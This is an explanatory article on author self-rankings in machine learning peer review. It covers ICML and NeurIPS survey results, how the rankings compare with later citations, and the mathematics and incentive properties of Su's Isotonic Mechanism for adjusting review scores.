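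Some of that 34% must come from noise in the decisions. The experiment with two committees at the same conference gives a rough comparison. Suppose we pick at random one paper that the first committee accepted and one that it rejected. Based on the counts that Beygelzimer and colleagues reported, the second committee would make the same choice between them about 41% of the time and the opposite choice about 7% of the time. In the remaining half or so of cases, it would accept both or reject both. If a coin toss settled those cases, the second committee would contradict the first on about 33% of pairs, close to the authors' 34%.

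This doesn't prove that an author is as good a judge as a committee. An author's task is harder in one way, because one author's papers probably resemble each other more than two random papers do. A committee's scores would also break many of its ties more accurately than a coin flip. Still, a disagreement rate of one third is no reason to dismiss authors' rankings, since a second set of reviewers might not do much better.

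### How often do co-authors disagree?

The survey also included 1,357 cases in which two co-authors ranked the same two joint papers. When neither ranked the papers as tied, they disagreed on the order 32% of the time.

If two co-authors judged independently and each picked the better paper 80% of the time, they would disagree on 32% of pairs (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). But co-authors talk to each other and know about the same failed experiments and earlier rejections, so they may make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes don't show up as disagreement, so their real accuracy could be lower than 80%. Co-authors may also have applied different standards, with one ranking by originality and the other by how complete the work was.

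Rastogi and colleagues think this disagreement between authors challenges the idea that papers have a true quality. If papers had one, authors should at least know which of their own are better. The researchers suggest that nobody may be able to rank papers objectively. They also criticise Su's original proposal for treating an author's ranking as a gold standard.

The first objection is weaker if "true value" means the expected review score, which doesn't depend on whether a paper's authors can guess it. The second objection is harder to answer, because two co-authors with opposite rankings can't both be right about which paper has the higher expected score. Any method that uses rankings therefore has to work even when many of them are wrong.

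### The ICML 2023 survey

On January 26, 2023, right after the ICML submission deadline, Su and colleagues emailed a survey to the conference's authors. Those with several submissions ranked them by perceived quality on a purpose-built website and could declare ties. The email said that ICML wouldn't use the answers in its decisions.

Of the 18,535 authors, 5,634 (30.4%) completed the survey. Most of them had only one paper, but 1,342 authors with several submissions ranked theirs. Their rankings covered 2,592 papers, or 39.6% of all submissions, and the longest included 17 papers. The team ran similar surveys at the next two ICMLs, and in 2025 it collected 3,749 rankings of 3,171 papers.

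The authors who answered weren't a random sample. Their papers had a slightly higher average score before rebuttal (4.66) than all submissions (4.53), and authors with many papers were less likely to respond. The response rate was 35.5% among authors with three submissions and 23.9% among those with seven. Authors who are unsure how to rank their papers may be less willing to try, which would make authors look better informed than they are.

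About 60% of respondents said they were highly confident in their ranking, and 59.4% said they would probably give the same ranking if ICML used it to make decisions. The other 40% or so did not say they would, even though their survey answers had no consequences for them.

### What did reviewers think of the authors' favourites?

Before rebuttal, the papers that authors ranked first scored 4.80 on average, and those they ranked last scored 4.50. With so many authors, this 0.30-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. But it is small compared with the 1.61-point gap between the average scores of ICML's rejected papers and its posters after rebuttal.

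Noise that raises review scores as often as it lowers them mostly cancels out in an average over 1,342 authors, so the gap in expected scores must also be about 0.30 points. Su and colleagues say that a small gap is unsurprising because scores are noisy, but this kind of noise would not shrink the average gap much. Either reviewers see little difference between most authors' best and worst papers, or authors often put them in the wrong order, or authors rank by standards that reviewers don't share.

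Noise does affect how often an individual author's ranking appears to be wrong. For 42.2% of authors, the last-ranked paper scored at least as high as the first-ranked one, but some of these authors may have ranked their papers correctly. If the difference between two papers' average scores has a standard deviation of 1.22 points, as in the earlier example with three reviewers per paper, a paper that really is 0.30 points better will receive the lower average score about 40% of the time.

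Authors largely anticipated this. Su and colleagues asked them to estimate the probability that their last-ranked paper would score at least as high as their first-ranked one, and the average answer was 36.6%. This was slightly overconfident about their rankings, but much more accurate than the forecasts at NeurIPS, where authors expected two to three times as many acceptances as they got.

ICML's decisions also favoured the papers that authors preferred.

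| Outcome at ICML 2023 | First-ranked papers | Last-ranked papers |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn, or rejected without full review | 9.02% | 16.24% |
| Rejected | 53.20% | 57.68% |
| Accepted as a poster | 33.31% | 23.85% |
| Accepted for a talk | 4.47% | 2.24% |

ICML accepted 37.8% of all papers that their authors ranked first and 26.1% of those they ranked last. Some of that difference arose because authors decide which papers to withdraw. Among the papers that stayed in the process, the rates were 41.5% and 31.1%.

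Authors might also have defended their favourites more vigorously. First-ranked papers gained slightly more during the rebuttal period, 0.23 points against 0.20. Their rebuttals were somewhat longer among both accepted papers (256 words against 229) and rejected ones (314 against 280), though neither difference was statistically significant. More vigorous rebuttals can't explain the gap of 0.30 points, which existed before authors replied to the reviews.

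After the decisions, authors could revise their rankings, and only 103 of 1,328 (7.8%) did. This is weak evidence that the rest stood by their original opinions, because the second form showed the old ranking and authors could resubmit it with one click.

### Talks and awards

Authors had ranked 84 of the papers that ICML accepted for talks, and 69.1% of these were at least one author's first choice. Authors had also ranked three of the six Outstanding Paper Award winners, and each of the three was at least one author's first choice.

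If each of the 1,342 authors names one first choice, at most 1,342 of the 2,592 ranked papers, or 52%, can be first choices. (Ties for first place could raise this share, while co-authors who share a first choice lower it.) If talks had nothing to do with rankings, we would therefore expect at most about 44 first choices among the 84 papers, but there were 58. The difference is real, but smaller than it appears from the 69.1% alone. The awards add almost no evidence, since three papers picked at random would all be first choices about 14% of the time.

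### Co-authors at ICML

Co-authors disagreed about as often at ICML as they had at NeurIPS. Su and colleagues compared how co-authors ranked the same two papers and grouped the cases by the gap between the papers' average review scores. Co-authors disagreed in 30.7% of 433 cases when the scores were within a point of each other, and in 26.1% of 291 cases when they were more than a point apart.

Su and colleagues conclude that co-authors agree more easily when the quality gap is larger. That is plausible, but a difference of under five percentage points between groups of this size could easily be due to chance. More strikingly, co-authors disagreed about a quarter of the time even when reviewers saw a clear difference. Some of these papers may have had similar expected scores, though, because noise can produce a large gap in review scores.

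### Citations sixteen months later

A ranking could contain information that review scores don't. An author may rank a paper first because it opens up a new line of work, while reviewers mark it down for thin experiments. Su and colleagues tested this by comparing the rankings with later citations.

They looked up the papers on Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, and counted citations from July 23, 2023, when ICML opened, to November 22, 2024. After discarding papers that they couldn't match reliably, they were left with 1,527 papers by 797 authors who had each ranked several submissions. The median paper had 4 citations, and the mean was 14.73.

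They then compared each author's highest- and lowest-ranked papers, separately for authors with several accepted papers and those with several rejected or withdrawn ones.

| Citations per paper | Highest-ranked | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers (280 authors), mean | 27.36 | 13.82 |
| Accepted papers, median | 8 | 6 |
| Accepted papers, upper quartile | 21 | 15 |
| Rejected papers (343 authors), mean | 12.41 | 6.36 |
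| Rejected papers, median | 3 | 2 |
| Rejected papers, upper quartile | 8 | 5 |

When Su and colleagues say that first-ranked papers received twice as many citations as last-ranked ones, they are comparing means. The typical first-ranked paper did only slightly better than the typical last-ranked one. Among accepted papers, the median was 8 citations for first-ranked papers and 6 for last-ranked papers, and the lower quartile was 3 for both. Most of the difference in means comes from a small number of very highly cited papers, which authors had more often ranked first.

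Authors' rankings were also informative between first and last place. The later journal version, *Self-rankings as a predictor of scientific impact beyond peer review*, gives average citations by position for authors with at least three accepted papers. Papers in first, second, third and last place averaged 41.57, 19.39, 14.32 and 12.83 citations. For rejected or withdrawn papers, the averages were 9.75, 8.40, 6.34 and 6.18. The averages for accepted papers are based on only 76 rankings, so one highly cited paper could change them a lot.

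### How well did authors pick out the hits?

Of the 1,527 papers, 22 had more than 150 citations, and 17 of these were ranked first by at least one of their authors. Chance could account for many of the 17, because the 797 authors could have had up to 797 different first choices, or 52% of the papers. A random 22 papers would therefore include at most 11 or 12 first choices on average, or slightly more if some authors ranked papers as tied for first.

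Seventeen first choices is still clearly more than the expected 11 or 12. If each paper independently had a 52% chance of being a first choice, 17 or more would come up only about 1.4% of the time. Comparing first and last places also helps account for the number of co-authors, because a paper with more co-authors has more chances of being ranked either first or last. Of the 22 papers, 17 were at least one author's first choice and five were at least one author's last choice. One paper is in both counts because its authors disagreed.

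Of the papers that authors ranked highest, 4.18% got more than 100 citations, about three times the share among those ranked lowest. A conference that looked only at authors' first choices would therefore keep most of the future highly cited papers while setting aside about half of the papers. It would still have very little idea which of the several hundred first choices would become highly cited.

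### The paper with 979 citations

The most-cited paper has 979 citations. Its authors ranked it first among their submissions, but reviewers scored it lower than the others. This one paper accounts for a surprising amount of the evidence that authors predict citations better than reviewers do.

If the paper appears once among the 280 highest-ranked accepted papers, removing it lowers their average from 27.36 citations to about 23.9. Removing it also lowers the average of the lower-scored papers, so the reviewers look better while the authors look worse.

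| How the accepted papers were split | Gap in mean citations | Gap without the 979-citation paper |
|---|---|---|
| By the author's ranking | 13.5 | about 10.1 |
| By review score after rebuttal | 7.9 | about 11.4 |

On this rough calculation, review scores separate the accepted papers slightly better than the authors' rankings do once a single paper is removed. If several of its authors answered the survey, that paper would count more than once, and removing it would favour the review scores even more. The medians and quartiles, which one extreme paper hardly affects, show no difference between the two methods. Both give a median of 8 against 6 and an upper quartile of 21 against 15.

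Su and colleagues point out that only the gap for rankings was statistically significant. But this doesn't establish that rankings are the better predictor, particularly when one paper increases that gap and shrinks the other.

The evidence favors authors' rankings over review scores more strongly among rejected papers. The highest-ranked of these averaged about six more citations than the lowest-ranked, while the higher-scored averaged less than one citation more than the lower-scored. The most-cited rejected paper had 253 citations, but removing it would lower the average for highest-ranked papers only from 12.41 to about 11.7, so most of the gap would remain. Su and colleagues suggest that reviewers may take less care over the exact score once a paper is below the acceptance threshold.

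### Other reasons why favourites might be cited more

Authors can make their own predictions come true by posting a favourite paper online earlier, citing it more in their later work, or spending more time promoting it. Su and colleagues checked each of these possibilities.

On average, the highest-ranked papers appeared online on March 4, 2023, and the lowest-ranked papers on March 8. A four-day gap can't explain a twofold difference in citations. However, more of the lowest-ranked papers appeared either very early or very late. Papers that came out late, perhaps after ICML rejected them, had less time to collect citations before the count ended, while those that came out early had more, so the two effects may partly cancel out.

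For 649 authors, Su and colleagues could also exclude every citation from a paper that shared an author with the cited one. The highest-ranked papers still had more citations. This is a good test of whether direct self-citation explains the difference, though it still counts citations by colleagues and former students who weren't co-authors.

The check on promotion is less convincing. In the first two months after the conference opened, the highest-ranked papers averaged 1.62 citations, more than twice the figure for the lowest-ranked. Su and colleagues argue that new papers take months to write, so publicity at the conference can't have produced these early citations. But authors had posted over half of the papers online before they saw their reviews, and could have been promoting them since then. The test also covers only two of the sixteen months.

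A more basic problem is that citations depend partly on a paper's topic. Comparing papers by the same author removes differences in fame but only some of the differences in research area, since an author might submit one paper on large language models and another on a less popular area of statistics. If the author ranks the language-model paper first and it collects more citations, the ranking has predicted popularity, but not necessarily quality.

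Stars on GitHub, a site where researchers share their code, show the same pattern. Users star a project to bookmark it or show appreciation. Among accepted papers, the highest-ranked averaged 755 stars and the lowest-ranked averaged 347. Among rejected papers, the averages were 90 and 33. These figures come from only 232 authors. They also have the same weakness as the citation counts, because an author who thinks highly of a paper will probably put more work into releasing its code.

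### Do citations measure quality?

These checks would matter little if citations had little to do with quality. Su and colleagues defend citations as a sign that other researchers have noticed an idea and found it useful. They also point to earlier work in which citations reflected quality better in computer science and mathematics than in other fields.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. In *Looking for Landmarks* (2009), Allen, Jones and colleagues had two experts assess each of 687 papers associated with the Wellcome Trust, a funder of medical research, soon after publication. Three years later, the papers the experts had rated highly generally had more citations, but there were important exceptions, and the researchers advise against judging single papers by citations alone. *A memory-theoretic account of citation propagation* describes a study in which chemists picked the most significant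 articles from an issue of a leading journal. Their choices had a correlation of only 0.19 with citations 13 years after publication.

A paper's existing citations can also affect how many more it gets. In an experiment from *Status drives how we cite* (2020), researchers rated papers they had cited, and some of them saw each paper's citation count first. Seeing a low count made them think less of a paper's quality, significance and novelty. A small early lead in citations, whether from merit or from an author's publicity, could therefore grow over time.

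*Quantifying perceived impact of scientific publications* (2016) reports a large survey in which citations matched authors' judgments well, but only when authors compared their own papers with each other. When they compared their papers with other people's, they favoured their own. The agreement on their own papers may be because authors know them well, or because they had already seen the citation counts and adjusted their opinions to fit.

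The ICML authors ranked their papers nearly six months before the period in which Su and colleagues counted citations, so they can't have based their rankings on those citations. But some may have had hints, because over a quarter of the papers were online before the submission deadline. An author whose paper had already drawn attention would have had a good reason to rank it first.

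## How does the Isotonic Mechanism adjust scores with an author's ranking?

*You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (Su, 2021) introduced the Isotonic Mechanism to combine review scores with an author's ranking of their own papers. The mechanism makes the smallest changes to the raw scores that bring them into agreement with the ranking. If the scores already agree with it, they stay the same.

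### The closest scores that fit the ranking

Suppose an author submits *n* papers, and number them in the author's order, so that paper 1 is the favourite and paper *n* comes last. Their raw scores are *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ. The mechanism finds the adjusted scores *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ that

minimise (*y*₁ − *r*₁)² + … + (*y*ₙ − *r*ₙ)²

subject to *r*₁ ≥ *r*₂ ≥ … ≥ *r*ₙ

Statisticians call this isotonic regression ("isotonic" means order-preserving).

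Su and colleagues give an example with four papers, A, B, C and D. Their raw scores are 8, 7, 4 and 3, and the author ranks them A, C, B, D. The scores and the ranking conflict only over B and C, because reviewers gave B three more points than C but the author ranks C higher. Several different adjustments to the scores would remove the conflict.

| Change | A | B | C | D | Total squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
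| Swap the scores of B and C | 8 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 18 |
| Lower B to C's score | 8 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Raise C to B's score | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Give both their average | 8 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

The author ranked C above B, and giving both papers their average score keeps them as close to their raw scores as that ranking allows. Scoring C strictly higher than B would move them further away. The discrepancy, or adjusted score minus raw score, is −1.5 for B and +1.5 for C.

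Squaring the changes ensures that there is a single answer. If the mechanism minimised the plain sum of the changes, any shared score between 4 and 7 would do equally well, because each would change the scores by 3 points in total. Squaring also has a statistical justification if the noise follows the same bell curve for every paper. In that case, of all the scores that fit the ranking, the closest are also the ones that, if true, would make the observed scores most probable.

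### The algorithm step by step

A computer can find the answer very quickly with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm:

1. List the raw scores in the author's order.
2. Go down the list until a score is higher than the one before it, and replace the two with their average.
3. Compare that average with the score before it. If the average is higher, include that paper in the group too, and keep checking backwards until the conflict is gone.
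4. Carry on down the list, treating each group as a unit.

For the ranking A, C, B, D, the scores in that order are 8, 4, 7 and 3. B's 7 is above C's 4, which contradicts the ranking, so the algorithm replaces both scores with their average, 5.5. That is below A's 8 and above D's 3, so the algorithm stops. In the original order, the adjusted scores are 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3.

The backward check in step 3 matters for a ranking such as C, D, B, A, which puts the scores in the order 4, 3, 7, 8. B's 7 is higher than D's 3, so both papers get their average, 5. But 5 is higher than C's 4, so C joins the group and all three get 4.67. A's 8 is higher than 4.67, so A joins too and all four papers get 5.5.

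| Author's ranking | A (raw score 8) | B (7) | C (4) | D (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| A, C, B, D | 8 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3 |
| D, A, B, C | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| D, C, B, A | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Every row adds up to 22, because replacing scores with their average doesn't change their total. An author's ranking can therefore move points between papers but can't add any. No paper can end up above the author's highest raw score or below the lowest. The paper the author ranks first never loses points, and the one ranked last never gains any. If an author has only one paper, its score stays the same because there is nothing to rank it against.

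Authors who can't choose between two papers may declare a tie. The mechanism then ignores that comparison, so the two scores can still differ. As Su and Su point out, an author who calls all their papers equally good leaves every raw score unchanged.

To handle a tie, the algorithm lists the tied papers from highest to lowest raw score. If the author ranks C first, A and B joint second, and D last, the list is 4, 8, 7, 3. C, A and B all get 6.33, and D stays at 3. The same approach works for coarser rankings. *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism* (Su, 2022) suggests that an author with many papers could pick out the top 10%, then the next 10%, and so on, without ordering the papers within each group.

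### Why a true ranking can't increase the total error

In the earlier example of review noise, one paper had a true value of 6.0 but a raw score of 5.33, and another had a true value of 5.5 but a raw score of 6.0. If the same author wrote both and ranked them correctly, the mechanism would give each a score of 5.67. The total squared error would fall from 0.69 to 0.14.

A correct ranking never increases the total squared error. Su proves this by treating a list of scores as a point in space. For two papers, the two scores are the point's horizontal and vertical positions. The points that fit the ranking fill the half of the plane on one side of the diagonal line where the two scores are equal. With *n* papers, the space has *n* dimensions, and the squared distance between two points is the total squared difference between the two lists of scores.

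The region that fits the ranking is convex, meaning a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The raw scores, the adjusted scores and the true values form a triangle. The adjusted scores are the point in the region closest to the raw scores. If the ranking is correct, the true values also lie in the region.

In the triangle formed by the raw scores, the adjusted scores and the true values, the angle at the adjusted scores must be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step from the adjusted scores towards the true values would stay inside the region and end closer to the raw scores, but the adjusted scores are already the closest point in the region. The side opposite an angle this large is the triangle's longest, and it runs between the raw scores and the true values, so the adjusted scores are at least as close to the true values as the raw scores were.

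Su states the result for the expected error, but the argument works for every possible set of reviewers and any kind of noise. By the same argument, the total squared error falls by at least the total squared change in the scores.

The guarantee covers the total error across an author's papers, so an individual paper's score can become less accurate. Suppose reviewers give one paper its true value of 5.5, but give the same author's better paper a 4 when its true value is 6. The mechanism gives both 4.75. The total squared error falls from 4 to about 2.1, but the first paper loses three quarters of a point because reviewers misjudged the other one.

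### What happens if the ranking is wrong

Co-authors in the NeurIPS and ICML surveys disagreed about the order of two papers roughly 30% of the time, so many rankings must be wrong. The harm depends on how far apart the papers are. The table shows the expected effect for an author with two papers, each with three reviewers, if single scores have bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the earlier example.

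| Gap between the true values | Change in total squared error with the correct ranking | With the reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | −24% | −23% |
| 1 point | −15% | −2% |
| 2 points | −4% | +88% |

When two papers are nearly equal in quality, the reversed ranking helps almost as much as the correct one, because their scores should be close and averaging them reduces noise whichever paper the author prefers. When the papers are far apart in quality, their raw scores are usually in the right order already, so a correct ranking rarely changes them. A wrong ranking of such papers usually makes the mechanism average two scores that should be far apart.

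Authors probably make fewer mistakes when ranking papers that differ a lot. The table also shows that a drop in squared error is weak evidence that authors ranked their papers correctly.

Guo, Su and colleagues (2023), in *An Isotonic Mechanism for Overlapping Ownership*, work out the extreme case in which all of an author's papers are equally good. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in a paper's raw score. If the noise follows a bell curve, the expected total squared error falls from *n*σ² to

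σ² × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)

That is a reduction of 25% for two papers, 48% for four and 71% for ten. The author's ranking contains no information in this case, because any order is as good as any other, so the whole improvement comes from averaging.

### How the error grows with the number of papers

Authors' papers usually do differ in quality. Let *V* be the gap between the true values of an author's best and worst papers. Su adapts a known theorem about isotonic regression to show how the error grows if the author ranks the papers correctly, the noise follows a bell curve, and σ and *V* stay fixed while *n* increases. For the least favourable set of true values within that range, the expected total squared error is eventually between 0.41 and 7.56 times

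*n*^(1/3) × σ^(4/3) × *V*^(2/3)

The raw scores have an expected total squared error of *n*σ². With eight times as many papers, this error is eight times as large, but the expression above only doubles, so it falls to a quarter per paper. This is because more papers within the same range must lie closer together, which lets the mechanism average out noise between neighbours.

The improvement depends on the range staying fixed. If every paper is much better than the next, the raw scores will almost always be in the right order, so the mechanism will change very little and its error will be close to *n*σ². The expression keeps growing as *V* increases, but the actual error doesn't, because by the triangle argument it is never larger than the error of the raw scores.

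The theorem also doesn't guarantee any particular improvement for an author with a realistic number of papers, though it shows why more papers should help. Its upper limit is below *n*σ² only if *n* is greater than about 21 × *V*/σ. If the best and worst papers are 2 points apart and σ is 0.87 points, the author would need about 48 papers. The longest ranking in the ICML 2023 survey had 17.

### Scores that don't follow a bell curve

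Review scores are whole numbers on a limited scale. On a ten-point scale, a paper with a true value of 9 can score at most one point above it, so its scores will usually vary less than those of a paper with a true value of 5. The simple model of true value plus noise doesn't account for this, because it assumes the noise has the same distribution for every paper.

Yan, Su and Fan (2025), in *Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review*, allow the amount of noise to depend on the paper's true value. They assume that scores come from an exponential family, a broad class of probability distributions that includes the bell curve. The probability of a score *x* has the form

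*e*^(θ*x* − *b*(θ)) × *c*(*x*)

where θ depends on the paper, and the functions *b* and *c* are the same for all papers. The average score is the first derivative of *b* at θ, and the variance is the second derivative, so a paper's true value also determines how much its scores vary.

The most natural member of this class for review scores is the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in a fixed number of trials. With ten trials, the variance is 2.5 for a paper with a true value of 5 and 0.9 for one with a true value of 9.

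Yan and colleagues then look for the true values that fit the author's ranking and make the observed scores as probable as possible. A theorem that Barlow and Brunk published in 1972 shows that the answer is always the same as in isotonic regression, regardless of the distribution. Raw scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3 with the ranking A, C, B, D still become 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. A conference can therefore use the same algorithm without knowing which distribution its scores follow.

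Yan and colleagues show that, under the new model, the error still grows with the cube root of *n* when the range of true values is fixed, where σ² is now the largest variance within that range. They also prove that even a method designed for the exact distribution would have a worst-case error of about the same order, as long as the variance isn't tiny across most of the range.

The mechanism treats all raw scores as equally reliable, so when it averages them, a score based on five confident reviews counts the same as one based on two hesitant reviews. Su and colleagues suggest that weighting scores by the reviewers' confidence could improve the results.

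### Papers with several authors

Co-authors may rank the same papers differently, and each may have other papers of their own. Su and colleagues compare three ways of combining their rankings.

Suppose Ada is an author of papers X, Y and Z, which have raw scores of 5, 6 and 7. Ben is a co-author of Y and Z but not X. Ada ranks the papers X, Y, Z from best to worst, the opposite of the reviewers' order. Ben agrees with the reviewers that Z is better than Y.

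| | X | Y | Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 5 | 6 | 7 | 18 |
| Simple averaging | 6 | 6 | 6.5 | 18.5 |
| Greedy strategy | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Multi-owner strategy | 5 | 6.25 | 6.75 | 18 |

**Simple averaging** runs the mechanism separately for each author and then averages each paper's results. Ada's ranking gives all three papers a 6, and Ben's leaves Y at 6 and Z at 7. X ends up with 6 because only Ada ranked it, Y also gets 6, and Z gets 6.5, the average of 6 and 7. This strategy uses every comparison the authors made, and ICML 2026 chose it because it had reduced errors the most in earlier tests.

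But simple averaging doesn't always preserve the total. X gains the full point from Ada's ranking, while averaging in Ben's opinion halves Z's one-point loss, so the total for the three papers rises by half a point.

Simple averaging can also override a unanimous first choice. Ada is the only author of X and ranks it first, but it still ends up below Z. This would happen even if Ben agreed with Ada that Y was better than Z, because his ranking would then give both papers 6.5, and their final scores would be 6.25, above X's 6. Su and Su write that a paper ranked first by all its authors is guaranteed an adjusted score at least as high as their other submissions. That is true if the same people wrote all the papers, but not in this example. Simple averaging does guarantee that a paper ranked first by all its authors won't fall below its raw score.

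**The greedy strategy** starts with the author who has the longest ranking, adjusts the scores of all that author's papers, and then removes the author and those papers. It repeats this with the remaining authors and papers until every paper has a score. Ada's ranking is the longest and covers all three papers, so Ben's ranking isn't used. If Ben had a fourth paper that Ada didn't coauthor, it would be the only one left and would keep its raw score.

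**The multi-owner strategy** of Guo and colleagues divides the papers into blocks. It uses an author's ranking of a block only if that author wrote every paper in it, and it ignores comparisons between blocks. Here Y and Z form one block and X is on its own. Ada's ranking gives Y and Z 6.5 each, while Ben's leaves them at 6 and 7, so averaging the two results gives Y 6.25 and Z 6.75. X keeps its raw score of 5, because Ada's ranking of X above Y and Z compares papers in different blocks.

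The conference could also have put all three papers in one block. Ada is the only author who wrote all of them, so the result would be the same as with the greedy strategy. Larger blocks include more comparisons, but their papers usually have fewer authors in common.

Guo and colleagues measured this trade-off using the authorship of 3,813 papers at ICLR 2023, where 2,719 authors had at least two papers. A greedy division would have placed 2,584 papers in blocks of two or more, using rankings from 966 of these authors and 5,434 pairwise comparisons. Requiring at least two authors for each of these blocks would have reduced these totals to 1,488 papers and 1,448 comparisons.

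Finding the best division is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case, but the greedy method is fast. Guo and colleagues prove that it always achieves at least half of the best possible result when they measure a division by the sum of its squared block sizes.

Having more authors per block helps if they make different mistakes, but averaging won't remove mistakes that co-authors share. Guo and colleagues consider *L* authors who each see the papers' true values with independent error, and show that the part of the total error caused by differences between their rankings shrinks in proportion to 1/*L*.

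In a simulation with 2,048 papers, large blocks with few authors worked best when authors judged their papers accurately, but smaller blocks with more authors did better when authors' judgments were very noisy.

To encourage honesty, the greedy and multi-owner strategies discard some of what authors report. Under certain conditions, these strategies make truthful ranking the best choice for authors, whereas simple averaging can reward a false ranking.

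## Why would an author report the true ranking?

Suppose a conference asked authors to rate their own papers from 1 to 10 and averaged the ratings with the reviewers' scores. An author who thinks a paper deserves a 6 would gain by writing 10. The ratings would be useless if everyone did this, and an author who stayed honest while others inflated their ratings would be at a disadvantage.

A ranking limits how much authors can exaggerate the quality of their papers, because only one paper can come first. The Isotonic Mechanism leaves the total of an author's scores unchanged, so a false ranking can't increase it. A false ranking could still shift points to the papers where the author values them most. In *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism*, Su proves that, under three assumptions, authors never do better on average by misreporting their ranking.

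### What the theorem assumes

The first assumption is that the author knows how their papers rank by true value, meaning expected review score. They don't need to know the values themselves.

The noise must also be exchangeable, which means that swapping it between the author's papers doesn't change its probability. For example, paper A scoring one point too high and paper B two points too low must be as likely as A scoring two points too low and B one point too high. Independent noise with the same distribution for every paper meets this condition, even with a shared error added, such as a fashion that raises all of the author's scores by a point.

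Finally, the author's payoff must be a sum over their papers,

*U*(*r*₁) + … + *U*(*r*ₙ)

where *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ are the adjusted scores and *U* is the same function for every paper. *U* never decreases, and it is convex, so each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before. Going from 8 to 9, for example, must be worth at least as much as going from 5 to 6.

The author submits the ranking before seeing any reviews and tries to maximise the expected payoff. The conference must commit to using the ranking in the way it announced. Because of this commitment, Yan and colleagues distinguish the mechanism from cheap talk, the game theorists' term for communication that has no direct effect on anyone's payoff.

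### Two papers without noise

Suppose an author has two papers with true values of 8 and 4, and the reviewers score both correctly. If the author reports the true ranking, the scores stay at 8 and 4. If the author reverses it, the mechanism averages the scores and gives both papers a 6. Whether the author prefers an 8 and a 4 to two 6s depends on *U*.

| Value of a score *x* to the author | True ranking (8 and 4) | Reversed ranking (6 and 6) |
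|---|---|---|
| *x*² | 80 | 72 |
| Points above 5 | 3 | 2 |
| *x* | 12 | 12 |
| √*x* | 4.83 | 4.90 |

The first three payoffs are convex, and none of them gives the author a reason to lie. If every point is worth the same, the author is indifferent. The square root isn't convex, because each extra point is worth less than the one before. An author with this payoff would rather have two average scores than a good one and a bad one.

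The incentive to be honest also depends on the mechanism squaring the changes to the scores. If it minimised their plain sum instead, a conference could give both papers an 8, which would reward the author for lying. Guo and colleagues note that the truthfulness result would not hold for this method.

### What changes with noise

When reviews are noisy, an author sometimes does better by reporting a false ranking. Suppose two papers have true values of 7 and 5, and reviewers are equally likely to give them raw scores of 9 and 3 or of 5 and 7. The author's payoff is the sum of the squared scores.

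| Report | If the raw scores are 9 and 3 | If the raw scores are 5 and 7 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ranking | 9 and 3 (payoff 90) | 6 and 6 (72) | 81 |
| Reversed ranking | 6 and 6 (72) | 5 and 7 (74) | 73 |

An author who reverses the ranking gains 2 when the reviewers get the order wrong, but loses 18 when they get it right. Since the author has to submit a ranking before seeing the reviews, the true ranking is the better choice.

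Su's general proof compares lists of numbers by how spread out they are. One list majorizes another if they have the same total and, for every *k*, its *k* largest numbers add up to at least as much as the other's *k* largest. For example, (9, 3) majorizes (7, 5), which majorizes (6, 6). By the Hardy–Littlewood–Pólya inequality, if one list majorizes another, its total payoff is at least as high for every convex *U*.

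The proof then has four steps:

1. Write down the papers' true values in the order the author reports. The true ranking lists them from highest to lowest, and a false ranking lists the same values in another order. Because the noise is exchangeable, we can add the same noise to the same positions in both lists without changing the expected payoff of either ranking.
2. Add up the first *k* scores in each list. The noise is the same in both sums, but the true ranking puts the *k* best papers first, so its sum is at least as large.
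3. This stays true after the mechanism adjusts the scores. To get from the true list to the false one, we can move points from earlier positions to later ones in many small steps. A step within a group of papers that the mechanism has averaged changes nothing. A step between groups takes points from a higher group and gives them to a lower one, so the first *k* adjusted scores can't gain.
4. Both adjusted lists now run from highest to lowest, so their first *k* scores are also their *k* largest. The list from the true ranking therefore majorizes the other, and its total payoff is at least as high.

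In the example, adding noise of +2 and −2 to both lists turns the true list (7, 5) into (9, 3) and the false list (5, 7) into (7, 5). With noise of −2 and +2, both lists become (6, 6) after adjustment. The true ranking never does worse in these matched cases, although it can do worse for a particular set of reviews.

### How strong is the incentive?

If each extra point is worth strictly more than the last and no two papers have the same true value, every false ranking has a strictly lower expected payoff than the true one. But the difference can be tiny. For example, if four papers have true values of 8, 7, 6 and 4, the review scores have no noise, and the payoff is the sum of the squared scores, the true ranking gives 165, swapping the top two papers gives 164.5, and reversing the whole order gives 156.25. An author with a small personal reason to prefer the second paper could easily give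 up 0.5 to rank it first.

Yan and colleagues simulated three noisy reviews for each of four papers, using the same four true values, and compared all 24 possible rankings. The true ranking had the highest average payoff, and the next three each differed from it only by a swap of two adjacent papers.

In their simulation, the amount of noise depended on a paper's quality, so the noise wasn't exchangeable. Yan and colleagues prove that reporting the true ranking is still best for the author if the scores come from an exponential family, such as the binomial distribution. They prove this by swapping two papers at a time. Given any two different scores, the better paper is more likely to have received the higher one, and when it has, the correct order gives the author at least as much utility.

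An author who has never heard of these results may still misreport the ranking to try to gain an advantage. Su and colleagues warn that the mechanism could fail in practice if authors don't understand why honesty is in their interest.

### Why the conference can't ask for more than comparisons

A ranking leaves out how much better one paper is than another. Su therefore studied a broader class of questions, in which the author picks one of several answers. Each answer describes a set of possible true values, and the conference changes the raw scores as little as possible to fit the answer the author picked.

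Su proves that honesty can be an author's best strategy for every convex payoff only if the author's answers depend entirely on pairwise comparisons, such as whether paper A is better than paper B. Suppose A and B have true values of 6 and 5, and the reviewers score them correctly.

| Question | Scores after the honest answer | Scores after the false answer | Effect of lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the two papers average at least 6? | 6 and 5 | 6.5 and 5.5 | Higher total |
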